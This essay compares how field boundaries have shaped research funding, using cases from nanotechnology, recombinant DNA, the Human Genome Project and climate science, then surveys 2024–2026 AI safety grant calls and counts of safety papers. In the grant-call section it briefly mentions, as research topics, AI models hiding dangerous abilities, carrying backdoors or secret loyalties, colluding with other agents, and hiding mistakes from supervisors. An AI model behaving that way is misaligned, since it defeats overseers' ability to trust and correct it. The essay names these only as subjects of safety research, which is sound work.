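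Once the budget was secure, these promises became a liability. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies threatened to wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanomachines that escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. Scientists had just seen Europeans turn against genetically modified food out of fear, and they worried about their own funding. A Stanford biophysicist said that researchers needed to "divorce" themselves from "the lunatic fringe". The Foresight Institute accused Smalley of attacking Drexler's ideas to protect government funding. Foresight was not neutral, but Granqvist and Laurila also concluded that scientists wanted to keep public support to secure future funding.

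### The Drexler-Smalley debate

Smalley had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, and credited Drexler's writing with sparking an interest in the field. He argued that assemblers faced two problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would need many tiny manipulators to hold all the atoms around it. The manipulators would themselves be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough of them. The atoms they picked up would also stick to them. Drexler replied that assemblers would not need fingers, since ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, build proteins without them.

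The trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, presented the question as whether such devices are "physically possible". The two men largely failed to address each other's arguments, and Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children.

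Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the magazine was a participant in this dispute, along with the two scientists. They call such publications "para-scientific media", meaning outlets with close ties to scientific journals that also address other readers. The people who produce these outlets gain an audience from controversy. In this case, according to Kaplan and Radin, the magazine's producers helped turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions, which then influenced policy and research agendas.

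Simplifying the dispute in this way made it hard to place the views of some scientists who stood between Drexler and Smalley. The physicist Richard Jones, for example, considered Drexler's thinking original and took molecular machines seriously. But because physics works differently in water at the nanoscale, he thought engineers should copy the principles of biological machines instead of shrinking gears and factories.

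### Widening the label, then narrowing it

In *Field Expansion and Contraction*, Grodal (2018) studied five communities in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005 and offers an explanation of why disputes over the term worsened as funding grew. The core groups, futurists and government officials, at first welcomed newcomers and a loose definition because a larger field attracted more money and prestige. The money then attracted scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, some of whom stretched the definition further. This threatened the core groups' identity and access to resources, so they tried to return to a narrow definition and use it to decide who belonged.

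This seems to conflict with Granqvist and Laurila's account, in which scientists pushed the futurists out, but both can be true if the core groups wanted different narrow definitions. According to Granqvist and Laurila, the futurists first tried to return "nanotechnology" to its original meaning, self-replicating machines, and then began to move to other terms. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute complained in 1998 that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding", and expected that the futurists would have to keep finding new names for their goals. The futurists' definition lost because they had no control over the field's money, even though they had founded the field. Officials, who had budgets to spend, preferred to define nanotechnology by size.

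In AI safety, by contrast, the largest foundation funder still shares many of the field founders' concerns about extinction. If governments became the main funders, the founders' definition of AI safety might become as marginal as Drexler's definition of nanotechnology.

### What happened to molecular manufacturing's money

No single office decided to exclude molecular manufacturing. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains that the Initiative doesn't distribute grants but coordinates the federal agencies that do. The report also reprints the Initiative's official definition, which covers research and technology development at the "atomic, molecular, or macromolecular levels". On its face, this includes assemblers. The exclusion therefore came from how people applied the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar claim about AI safety.

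A draft of the 2003 law that expanded nanotechnology spending called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible and, if so, a timeline and research agenda. Legislators changed the wording late in the process, and the final text, as the National Academies reproduce it, orders a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, reported in 2004 that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The same law put federal nanotechnology spending on course to pass $1 billion a year in 2008.

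The change in wording mattered because self-assembly already worked. Molecules in cooling water arrange themselves into ice crystals, and manufacturers use similar processes every day. But simple self-assembly can't correct errors, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If one joint in 10,000 goes wrong, a device with 100 joints has a fault about 1% of the time, while a device with a million joints, the kind Drexler wanted to build, will almost never come out right.

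The study committee examined the larger question anyway. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the National Research Council's review, the committee wrote that the arguments for molecular manufacturing use accepted scientific knowledge but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas by experiment. Computer models can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee considered the work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering, and compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets. It thought the eventual speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems were impossible to predict.

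The committee still recommended defining some basic experimental steps and proof-of-principle studies, and funding researchers who could produce demonstrations linking the abstract models to the long-term vision. Four years later, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, "not even toward the basic exploratory experiments" the committee had called for.

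Molecular manufacturing had some private support. A sister organisation of the Foresight Institute gave small research grants, and Foresight offered a $250,000 prize for major advances. In 2005 Foresight relaunched itself with more emphasis on near-term applications and less on self-replicating machines, because its leaders thought that nobody would take them seriously otherwise. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) lists Jones and staff from several US national laboratories as participants. So by then mainstream scientists were at least discussing the subject with the people they had shut out, though joining a workshop is a much smaller commitment than funding experiments.

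### Was there anything to fund?

Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, objects to the story that ordinary scientists hijacked Drexler's word and took the money. Jones argues that *Engines of Creation* contained few specific details on which to base a laboratory programme, and that most of what became nanotechnology existed long before the Initiative. Semiconductor physicists, colloid chemists and materials scientists had their own problems and heroes, and adopted the new label when significant funding came with it. Some of the tenfold growth in nanotechnology funding therefore probably went to research that governments would have paid for under another name.

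Jones took part in these debates, had advised a national funding agency, and describes the essay as a personal view. But laboratory work supports the objection. By 2004 researchers in Australia had placed single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal, and others had used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out each step of a simple chemical reaction. In a comment on Keiper's article, Jones suggested that the Initiative had probably paid for some work of this sort, and that the work had so far proved harder and less useful than people expected. Only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the US by Jones's estimate, and the quarrel with Drexler hardly mattered in Asia.

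The lack of an experimental programme gave agencies a good reason to spend nothing on molecular manufacturing in 2000. That reason was weaker after 2006, when an expert committee had described the kinds of experiment worth supporting. It was also partly circular, because researchers usually need a grant to work out a research agenda, and the deleted study might have produced one. Legislators removed that study after lobbying by an industry group, and there is no sign that anyone had learned anything new about assemblers in the meantime. The deletion is the strongest evidence in the case that a boundary, and not only a judgement of merit, affected what the government paid for.

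The newsletters and hearings that Granqvist and Laurila studied don't show how much money was at stake. Molecular manufacturing had no federal funding before or after the Initiative, so any loss would consist of grants that were never made. To estimate that loss, someone would need to know how many researchers applied for such grants, how reviewers scored the applications, and whether similar proposals succeeded when they avoided Drexler's vocabulary. These sources don't provide that information. If hardly anyone applied, the agencies had little to reject, although scientists may have stayed away because they had heard the subject called a lunatic fringe.

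### Asilomar's narrow agenda

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms. The year before, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had called for a voluntary pause in some experiments with the technique, and the organisers wanted to decide how the work could safely resume. They openly limited the discussion to accidental harm, such as a modified bacterium escaping and causing disease, and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans.

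The participants agreed to match precautions to risk, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and required its grantees to follow them. Recombinant DNA research went ahead with public money and became the basis of the biotechnology industry. Nothing comparable is known about funding for the subjects left out, so Asilomar is evidence of how experts narrow an agenda, but not of whether doing so takes funding from other work.

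Critics such as Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy, conclude that the organisers turned a public question into a technical one. If the problem is containment, biologists are the obvious people to solve it, and citizens have little say in what the technology is for. Berg later defended the agenda. The meeting lasted only a few days, applications such as gene therapy were still speculative, and a broader discussion might have ended with no agreement on the immediate risks that laboratories faced.

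Berg's defence is reasonable for a meeting with a deadline, but it depends on someone taking up the postponed questions later. This happened for human genetics. A presidential commission reported on the ethics of human genetic engineering in 1982, and the committee that oversaw recombinant DNA research began reviewing gene therapy proposals in the same decade. Omitting weapons was more serious, because the Soviet Union was then building a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make more dangerous pathogens, although another session at Asilomar probably would not have stopped it.

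### The genome project's reserved share

The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of a person's DNA, began in 1990 with money set aside for questions that the Asilomar organisers had postponed. James Watson, who led the project at the National Institutes of Health, had promised about 3% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). In 1993 Congress required by law that at least 5% go to ELSI research, so the minimum would rise with the project's budget whether or not biologists valued the work.

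Francis Collins, Watson's successor, called the programme "unique among technology programs" in 1997 for considering such issues while the technology was still being developed. Its researchers studied issues such as genetic privacy and discrimination by insurers, but they had no authority over the sequencing. López cites assessments that the programme did more to insulate the project from criticism than to help scientists negotiate with the public. A critic with a grant from the project may become less inclined to question whether it should exist, and officials can point to the grant as proof that they are listening.

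The programme's defenders point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops US health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. ELSI-funded scholars had studied the problem and suggested remedies since the early 1990s. But patient groups and legislators also campaigned for the law for more than a decade, and nobody can say how much the research contributed. People disagree about the programme's success partly because they disagree about what the money was for. The reserved share clearly produced scholarship, but there is less evidence that it gave outsiders influence over the direction of genomics, as some people had wanted.

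Nanotechnology's planners copied the idea of funding research on ethical and social questions. Schummer notes in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology* that the Initiative funded this work from the beginning, and thinks policymakers had learned from the genome debates and the public rejection of genetically modified food. There were few specialists to spend the money at first. Mody (2008) writes in *The larger world of nano* that the field barely existed before 2003, but had a journal and a professional society within five years. Funding a new category of research can apparently create a community of researchers to do it, though public alarm over *Prey* and "gray goo" must have helped.

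The futurists who had spread the alarm gained little. Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified at a congressional hearing on the social implications of nanotechnology in April 2003. No futurists attended the Initiative's own workshop on the subject that December, and the workshop's report concentrated on the safety of nanomaterials, social divides and education. Concern about extreme risks had helped bring money and attention to research on ordinary ones. This is a form of crowding in, but it would not show up in a count of the futurists' grants.

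### Climate research: an imbalance in numbers

The boundary in climate research is harder to trace to specific people, but there are better figures for how much funding falls on each side of it. In *The misallocation of climate research funding*, Overland and Sovacool (2020) searched a database of 4.3 million research grants, worth $1.3 trillion and from 333 funders in 37 countries, to find out how much climate research funding went to social science. They think social science can answer the most urgent question, which is how to get societies to cut emissions.

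Overland and Sovacool searched the titles and summaries of grants with two sets of keywords. The short set had nine terms, such as "global warming", and missed some relevant work. The long set had 89 terms and caught many projects that only mentioned the climate. They averaged the two results and estimated that the natural and technical sciences received $40 billion for climate research from 1990 to 2018, almost nine times the $4.6 billion that went to the social sciences and humanities.

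Overland and Sovacool then read a random sample of 1,500 social science grants to see which were about reducing emissions. They put the total for such work at $393 million, which they described as 5.21% of all climate research funding and 0.12% of all research funding. The $393 million and the 5.21% are inconsistent with the $44.6 billion they report for all climate research, since $393 million is about 0.9% of that total and 5.21% would be about $2.3 billion. The share is small either way, but the widely quoted 0.12% shouldn't be treated as precise. The database also covers only competitive grants, so it leaves out much of the research money in countries such as China, France and Germany, where universities receive large basic allocations.

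Even an imbalance this large could reflect merit or cost. Overland and Sovacool reject the argument that natural science needs more money for equipment, since the average social science grant in their data was slightly larger. But they call some social science "wishy-washy", and an earlier review found that almost a third of 4,444 energy studies had no research design. Asked about the findings, Germany's main research funder said it chose proposals for their excellence and had no special programme for social science on reducing emissions, according to Eco-Business' *This surprising fact about research funding could explain why it’s so hard*. Nobody can check whether excellent proposals lost out without seeing the rejected ones. Overland and Sovacool accept that their data can't explain why funders divide the money as they do.

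*Science for whom?* (Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu, 2022) later cited an analysis of more than 400,000 climate publications, which found that the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave social science more prominence than its share of the literature would suggest. This doesn't contradict the earlier figures, because being cited in an official report is different from receiving grants. Still, the paper concluded that claims about the marginalisation of social science are difficult to substantiate with the data available.

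Sovacool and colleagues built a new dataset to improve on the 2020 estimate. They started with 114,201 possible projects at 154 research councils, removed duplicates and incomplete records, contacted the lead researchers, and collected questionnaires on 1,000 projects worth $2.27 billion. Communication studies and economics were among the disciplines that benefited most in this sample. But the sample includes only researchers who could be found and were willing to answer, and the search covered only records in English. One recipient couldn't remember "even what we spent the money on". Sovacool and colleagues describe the sample as illustrative, so it can't overturn the 2020 estimate.

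### Adaptation stops being taboo

The best-funded area in the same sample was adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change, for example with flood defences and drought-resistant crops. This would have surprised many people in the 1990s. Pielke and colleagues argued in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (2007) that campaigners and negotiators had long treated the subject as an embarrassment. Discussing it seemed like giving up on preventing climate change, and might give governments an excuse to keep burning coal. Al Gore's 1992 book *Earth in the Balance* had called adaptation a kind of laziness.

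Pielke and colleagues gave practical reasons for ending the taboo. Emissions cuts take decades to affect the climate, and the damage from storms and floods was rising anyway as more people moved to exposed places. Poor countries, which had done little to cause the problem, were also asking for help with its effects. Governments came to agree, and the Green Climate Fund, which they established in 2010, aims to divide its money equally between adaptation and cutting emissions.

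The boundary around climate policy therefore moved a long way, but the change can't be credited to a single article. Warming continued and its effects became harder to ignore, so even funders who didn't care about the taboo on adaptation would have spent more on it. Sovacool and colleagues rank adaptation first across projects pooled from three decades, so their ranking doesn't show when the change happened. It also doesn't show that adaptation took money from work on emissions, since spending on both could have grown.

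Overland and Sovacool exclude social research on adaptation from their $393 million figure because they think it doesn't address the most urgent question. Pielke and colleagues might well have counted it and so found a smaller gap.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who drew the boundary | What fell outside | What happened to its money | Did the boundary move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Scientists, officials and an industry group | Molecular manufacturing | No federal grants by 2010, according to Keiper; some private money | Slightly: a 2006 committee recommended experiments |
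| Asilomar | The scientists who organised the meeting | Biological weapons and human genetic modification | Unknown | Yes, for human genetics |
| Genome project | Project leaders, then Congress | Outside influence over the project itself | ELSI research got a reserved 3%, later at least 5% | Little, according to critics |
| Climate: social science | Nobody in particular | Much research on how societies can cut emissions | $4.6 billion for all social science and humanities, against $40 billion for natural and technical science, 1990–2018 | Unclear |
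| Climate: adaptation | Campaigners and negotiators | Preparation for the effects of warming | Later the best-funded area in a sample of 1,000 projects | Yes |

Excluded subjects were easiest to bring into a field when events made them more pressing or a legislature reserved money for them. The futurists in nanotechnology had neither advantage. Civic groups that want a larger share of AI safety funding might find some encouragement in the history of climate adaptation, and a warning in the genome project, where a guaranteed budget didn't bring a say in decisions.

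These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the cases that are easy to find are not a representative sample. Historians tend to write about disputes such as the one between Drexler and Smalley. They write less about fields whose founders drew a sensible boundary without much conflict, which may make boundaries look more harmful than they usually are. They also write less about excluded ideas that died without leaving a record, which may hide some of the harm. A government research programme also differs from a small group of foundations whose staff can change course in a few months.

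In a fairer test, researchers would list every new research programme that a set of funders launched in one decade, record what each left out at the time, and follow the excluded work for twenty years. They would have to choose the programmes before they knew which exclusions had become famous.

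## What funders' calls for proposals include and exclude

In a call for proposals, funders state what they will consider funding and usually some of what they won't. They do this before reading any applications, so the exclusions can't be a reaction to weak proposals in the same round. The calls issued between late 2024 and autumn 2026 don't follow a single definition of AI safety. Most limit the harms an applicant may address, several limit the methods, and one government programme excluded research on AI models themselves, which many people would consider the core of the field.

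### One funder, several calls

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) issued *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million over five months for technical work. The foundation was mainly worried about AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. The research areas included finding inputs that make a model misbehave despite its developers' efforts, and testing whether a model can hide dangerous abilities. None of the 21 areas dealt with discrimination or privacy.

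Open Philanthropy starred its favourite topics and marked three others with a dagger to warn applicants of a higher bar. Two of these were conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Philosophical work on the arguments that launched the field would therefore have been harder to get funded than tests of existing models.

The foundation admitted that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and didn't necessarily contain the most important research. The reviewers' existing knowledge helped determine what was eligible, so a funder doesn't always choose its reviewers to fit its definition.

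Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covered government policy, AI companies' own policies, international agreements, law, strategic analysis and technical tools for governance. Anyone could apply, but the foundation excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". The technical call covered different methods but set much the same limit on harms, so a team studying discriminatory welfare software would have had no better chance under the governance call.

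The governance call also covered work that other people would classify differently. Its technical category included model evaluations and cybersecurity for model weights, and its examples of other fundable projects included a publication on AI governance and a website that tracks companies' safety promises. A total of "governance" grants from such a programme will therefore include some technical work, some security work and perhaps some journalism.

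Coefficient Giving assessed applicants partly on "strategic judgment", which included giving more weight to larger problems. It said that familiarity with its general perspective would probably improve applicants' chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. It also preferred research projects at established institutions and first grants of at least $200,000 a year, so a small community group could meet every formal condition and still seem a poor fit.

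A subject that falls outside Coefficient Giving's calls on AI risk may still be funded from its other budgets. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* supports field-building and is not mainly for direct research or policy work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes another Coefficient Giving call, worth $10–30 million, for research and policy work to ensure that AI improves health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

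### Limits on methods and limits on harms

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a "technical research funding call" of up to $10 million with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google.org and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that AI agents that are safe individually may collude or come into conflict when they belong to different owners and interact on shared networks.

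The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes philosophical or policy work with no technical element, AI tools for democratic institutions, and technical fixes for unequal access to powerful agents. It also excludes much technical research, including the alignment of single models. The foundation says other channels already cover some of these topics, so an exclusion doesn't mean it considers a topic unimportant. It also seems to expect applicants to relabel their work, because it rejects projects that mainly improve AI's abilities and add a safety analysis afterwards, "regardless of framing". Open Philanthropy, by contrast, told applicants it might ask them to connect their proposals to its concerns about AI, which a team could do by adding a paragraph.

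Grantees in the multi-agent programme can't use the money for lobbying or political activity, and research that aims to promote a specific law is out of scope. These rules exclude a good deal of civic work, but they may have little to do with how anyone defines AI safety, since US tax law penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying on any subject.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the AI company's service for fine-tuning models (training them further for a particular purpose). Suggested topics include safeguards that survive tampering, and when narrow harmful training makes a model misbehave more widely. The company says that its list is not exhaustive and that it wants to hear about other safety projects. But offering credits limits which methods the grants can support, because the credits can't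 pay someone to conduct interviews, for example.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, defined the scope of its call by a type of harm. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* sought work on the danger that AI will give a small group lasting control over everyone else. Longview wanted applicants to focus on it rather than on "adjacent issues like AI safety". Yet the request's twelve priority areas included detecting secret loyalties in AI models, which closely resembles Open Philanthropy's research area on backdoors. They also included tools for collective deliberation, which the multi-agent funders excluded that same summer.

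Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* calls for work on how countries such as the UK and Japan can make AI development safer. It lists unchecked power, alongside weapons and human extinction, as a risk of the technology. Astralis therefore includes unchecked power in its safety case, while Longview treats it as a related but separate subject. Anyone who sorts grants by the funders' own labels would count some projects as AI safety and exclude similar ones.

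### A safety programme that excluded work on models

In October 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) opened a grant programme on "systemic" safety. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports an initial budget of £4 million, rising to £8.5 million. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) defines systemic safety as protecting societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of using AI.

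*Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024) uses misinformation to illustrate what is in scope. Fine-tuning a model to make its answers more accurate would be out of scope, but looking for ways to help people trust legitimate content, even when AI output is unreliable, would be in scope. It also suggests projects on courts, schools, labour markets and emergency services. The institute wanted work on the next two to five years and was less interested in highly advanced AI that might take much longer to develop.

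The AI Security Institute's systemic programme is evidence that funders do not always use "AI safety" to mean technical work on dangerous future models. The institute reports that it selected 20 projects for awards. But its separate call for alignment research, the Alignment Project, opened with £15 million, according to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. That is well above the systemic programme's full budget, although outside partners also support the Alignment Project.

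### Resilience instead of safety

The OpenAI Foundation prefers the term "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the Foundation in March 2026 to run the programme, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares the work to safeguards such as hydrants, building codes and circuit breakers, which societies introduced after they adopted fire and electricity. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that the Foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem.

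The programme begins with four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety, and AI's impact on young people. "Safety" here refers only to the behaviour of models, which is one of the four areas. A study of how companion chatbots affect teenagers would fit the programme without any assumptions about future AI systems. The economic effects of AI also belong under resilience in principle, but the Foundation put them in a separate programme because of their scale.

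None of the four areas is dedicated to governance or civic work, although Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI gives it a financial reason to avoid campaigns that would restrict the company. That can't fully explain such omissions, because Coefficient Giving didn't include public campaigning among its six governance subjects either.

Campaigners can apply to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, which offers $10 million from a coalition of ten philanthropies for US projects led by people affected by AI. Projects must address education, work, or the arts and humanities. Audits and evaluations of AI systems qualify, but projects that are only research do not. Civic funders also restrict methods, so a purely technical team would fit this call as poorly as a campaign group would fit the multi-agent call.

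| Call | Money offered | Harms or problems | Who can lead a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical, 2025 | About $40 million; grants of $50,000–$5 million | AI systems with goals nobody gave them | Researchers and research organisations |
| Coefficient Giving, governance, closed January 2026 | No stated total; first grants usually $200,000–$2 million a year | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Anyone |
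| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, 2026 | Up to $10 million; grants up to $1 million | Failures among interacting agents | Universities and non-profits; independent researchers with a sponsor |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Up to $50,000 each, in credits | Misuse and misalignment of models with public weights | Anyone whose safety project needs the credits |
| Astralis Foundation, 2026 | About $10 million; most grants $100,000–$2 million | Weapons, unchecked power, human extinction | Researchers, writers, builders and conveners |
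| AI Safety Institute, systemic, 2024 | £4 million, later £8.5 million; grants up to £200,000 | Damage to social systems and infrastructure | UK organisations that can host research, including civil society groups |
| Humanity AI, 2026 | $10 million; grants of $75,000–$1 million | Communities' lack of control over AI | US charities; individuals with a sponsor |

### What a separate call protects

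With a separate call, governance and civic applicants don't compete directly with technical ones. But the call protects funding for their work only if the funder sets a sum aside, as Humanity AI and the UK institute did. Coefficient Giving named no total for governance and committed only to funding proposals that met its usual standard.

Applicants to Coefficient Giving's governance call filled in a form, which staff read. The foundation closed the call in January 2026 so that those staff could spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. It still expected its total governance spending to keep growing that year, but the closure makes it harder for applicants the staff don't know to get funding.

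Different calls also have different judges. For the UK's systemic grants, outside peer reviewers made the first selection, with the option of a partial lottery, and an expert panel then advised the institute on the final choice. Shortlisted applicants to the institute's Challenge Fund, which pays for research on AI security and safety, instead develop their proposals with the institute's research staff. A project that combines two kinds of work has to apply to one of these calls, and the judges may understand only one kind.

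A proposal can also fit none of a single funder's calls. Open Philanthropy referred people whose ideas didn't fit its technical call to its governance call, which excluded proposals better suited to another of the foundation's AI programmes. As with the genome project's ethics budget, funding for related work doesn't give recipients a say over the main work. For example, researchers with systemic safety grants don't help decide which alignment projects the UK institute funds.

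### One project, several answers

Suppose a university laboratory and a nurses' union want to audit the AI agents that a hospital uses to assign shifts and rank patients by urgency. The nurses would choose which failures to look for, the laboratory would test for them, and both would take the results to the hospital's managers. The year-long project would cost $200,000.

Open Philanthropy's technical call would probably have covered only the laboratory's part, and only if the team tested for something like agents that hide their mistakes from supervisors. Coefficient Giving's governance call listed independent audits, but it was for work on global catastrophic risks, and a badly run rota isn't one. The applicants would have had to present the hospital audit as a trial run for auditing far more powerful systems.

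The multi-agent funders would reject an audit of one hospital's agents. They might accept an audit of several hospitals' agents as they bargain over staff and beds. The nurses could still take part, but their involvement would add little to the proposal's score because the funders select for scientific quality and technical expertise. Thinking Machines might give credits to the laboratory if the hospital used models with public weights, but the credits wouldn't cover anyone's wages.

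A British version would have suited the systemic safety grants if the team studied how the hospital relies on its agents and didn't try to improve the model. The institute encouraged teams that included civil society, but an organisation outside academia could lead only if it offered a research environment "of international standing", which few unions could claim. As a "project partner", the union would normally contribute its time and recover at most minor costs such as travel. It would need to be a co-applicant or a subcontractor to be paid for its time.

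Humanity AI would accept a US version under its labour and economy heading if the nurses ran the project and used the findings to change how the hospital worked. However, the lead organisation must have charitable tax status, which American unions generally lack. The university or an allied charity would therefore have to be the formal lead, even though the project would appeal to the funder mainly because nurses lead it.

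No funder in this comparison forbids community participation. The nurses have difficulty getting funded because the harm is too ordinary, their contribution earns no credit, or their organisation has the wrong legal form. Only the legal form would be easy to fix without changing the project.

### From calls to awards

Much of the money is awarded without an open call. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. The OpenAI Foundation was already finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants when Zaremba described the programme in June 2026, and the announcement included no way to apply. If staff look for projects themselves, the people they know and the places they search may affect funding more than any published definition does.

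Funders can also depart from their published scope. Open Philanthropy expected to support some research outside its 21 areas, and Coefficient Giving would consider exceptional governance proposals outside its six areas. But Coefficient Giving expected to support fewer projects than planned through its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026 and announced later that month that it was winding down its forecasting fund.

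A call for proposals can include a subject but offer less money for it than for others. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* typically offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000, with smaller amounts for work on human empowerment, AI insurance and open governance. These subjects may get less because they need less computing power. But Foresight judges all applicants on how much their work would reduce existential risk, which is easier to show for some subjects than for others.

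A call for proposals may have its largest effect on people who read it and decide not to apply. For example, if nurses who wanted to audit AI saw the phrase "global catastrophic risks" and didn't apply, the funder would have no rejected proposal to examine and might reasonably conclude that nurses weren't interested in this work.

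## What publication counts show about who is inside the field

Several teams have counted AI safety papers to find out how large the field is, which harms it studies and who works with whom. Their totals range from about 2,000 papers to more than 50,000, depending on how each team decides which papers belong and where it searches.

### How the rule sets the size

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It counts research on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real use "with minimal adverse side effects". Staff at the Center first labelled articles by hand. The team then wrote simple rules to predict those labels, many based on keywords, and kept the rules that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they flagged. It used these rules to roughly label a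 larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with a US author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

ETO's definition is deliberately broad and includes research on robustness, explainability and biased outputs. But ETO leaves out most work on privacy, is less likely to count public policy research, and excludes indirect effects, such as AI destabilising certain kinds of government. Even the broadest count therefore omits much governance work. ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates because there is no authoritative definition to check them against.

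Two narrower counts are much smaller than ETO's. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found 2,328 safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, found 2,182 at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Much of the gap arises because ETO covers the whole academic literature, while these counts cover only a few conferences.

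Silva and Oduro isolated the effect of the definition by reclassifying 4,317 papers that Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had already classified for *Mind the Gap!*. Of the 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* counted as safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% in that class. They put 31% in a separate class for reliability and explainability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. The two methods agreed much more about ethics, where Silva and Oduro kept the label for 81% of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classed as ethics.

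Much of the disagreement is about robustness. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety research includes a method that keeps an image classifier accurate on blurred photographs. Silva and Oduro count robustness as safety only for language models and AI agents, because they want to measure work on highly capable systems without every gain in reliability inflating the total.

The search terms in a literature review can act as a definition of AI safety, because they determine which papers are counted. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research to test the idea that AI safety is chiefly about existential risk. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to contain a term from a list about the stages of a system's life, but that list included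 "model", "data" and "system", so it can't have excluded many. The search returned 2,666 papers, and following the references of 11 influential ones added 117. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read these papers and kept 383.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to train a classifier when some training labels are wrong. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the papers on malevolent superintelligence. They conclude that AI safety continues a long engineering tradition and should welcome people who don't share the worry about extinction.

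The search terms partly explain that conclusion. Statisticians used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data long before anyone spoke of AI safety, so a search for the word also finds papers that build on their work. A search for "catastrophe" and "superintelligence" would have made the field look different. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did remove papers that gave no clear safety motivation, so the search terms don't fully explain the result. But the search ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints, where alignment researchers publish much of their work. It also had no terms for fairness or discrimination. The results cover a wide range of engineering work but little civic work.

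| Kind of research | ETO | *Mind the Gap!* | *Whose Safety?* | *AI Safety for Everyone* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of ordinary classifiers | Safety | Safety | Reliability | Safety |
| Biased outputs | Safety | Ethics | Ethics, unless mainly a problem of frontier-model safety | Only if the paper also matches the search |
| Privacy-preserving training | Mostly left out | Ethics | Ethics | Only if the paper also matches the search |
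| Law and public policy | Mostly left out | Ethics | Mostly ethics | Only if the paper also matches the search |

### Safety grew quickly, and ethics grew too

Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences, of which four were on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, and general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

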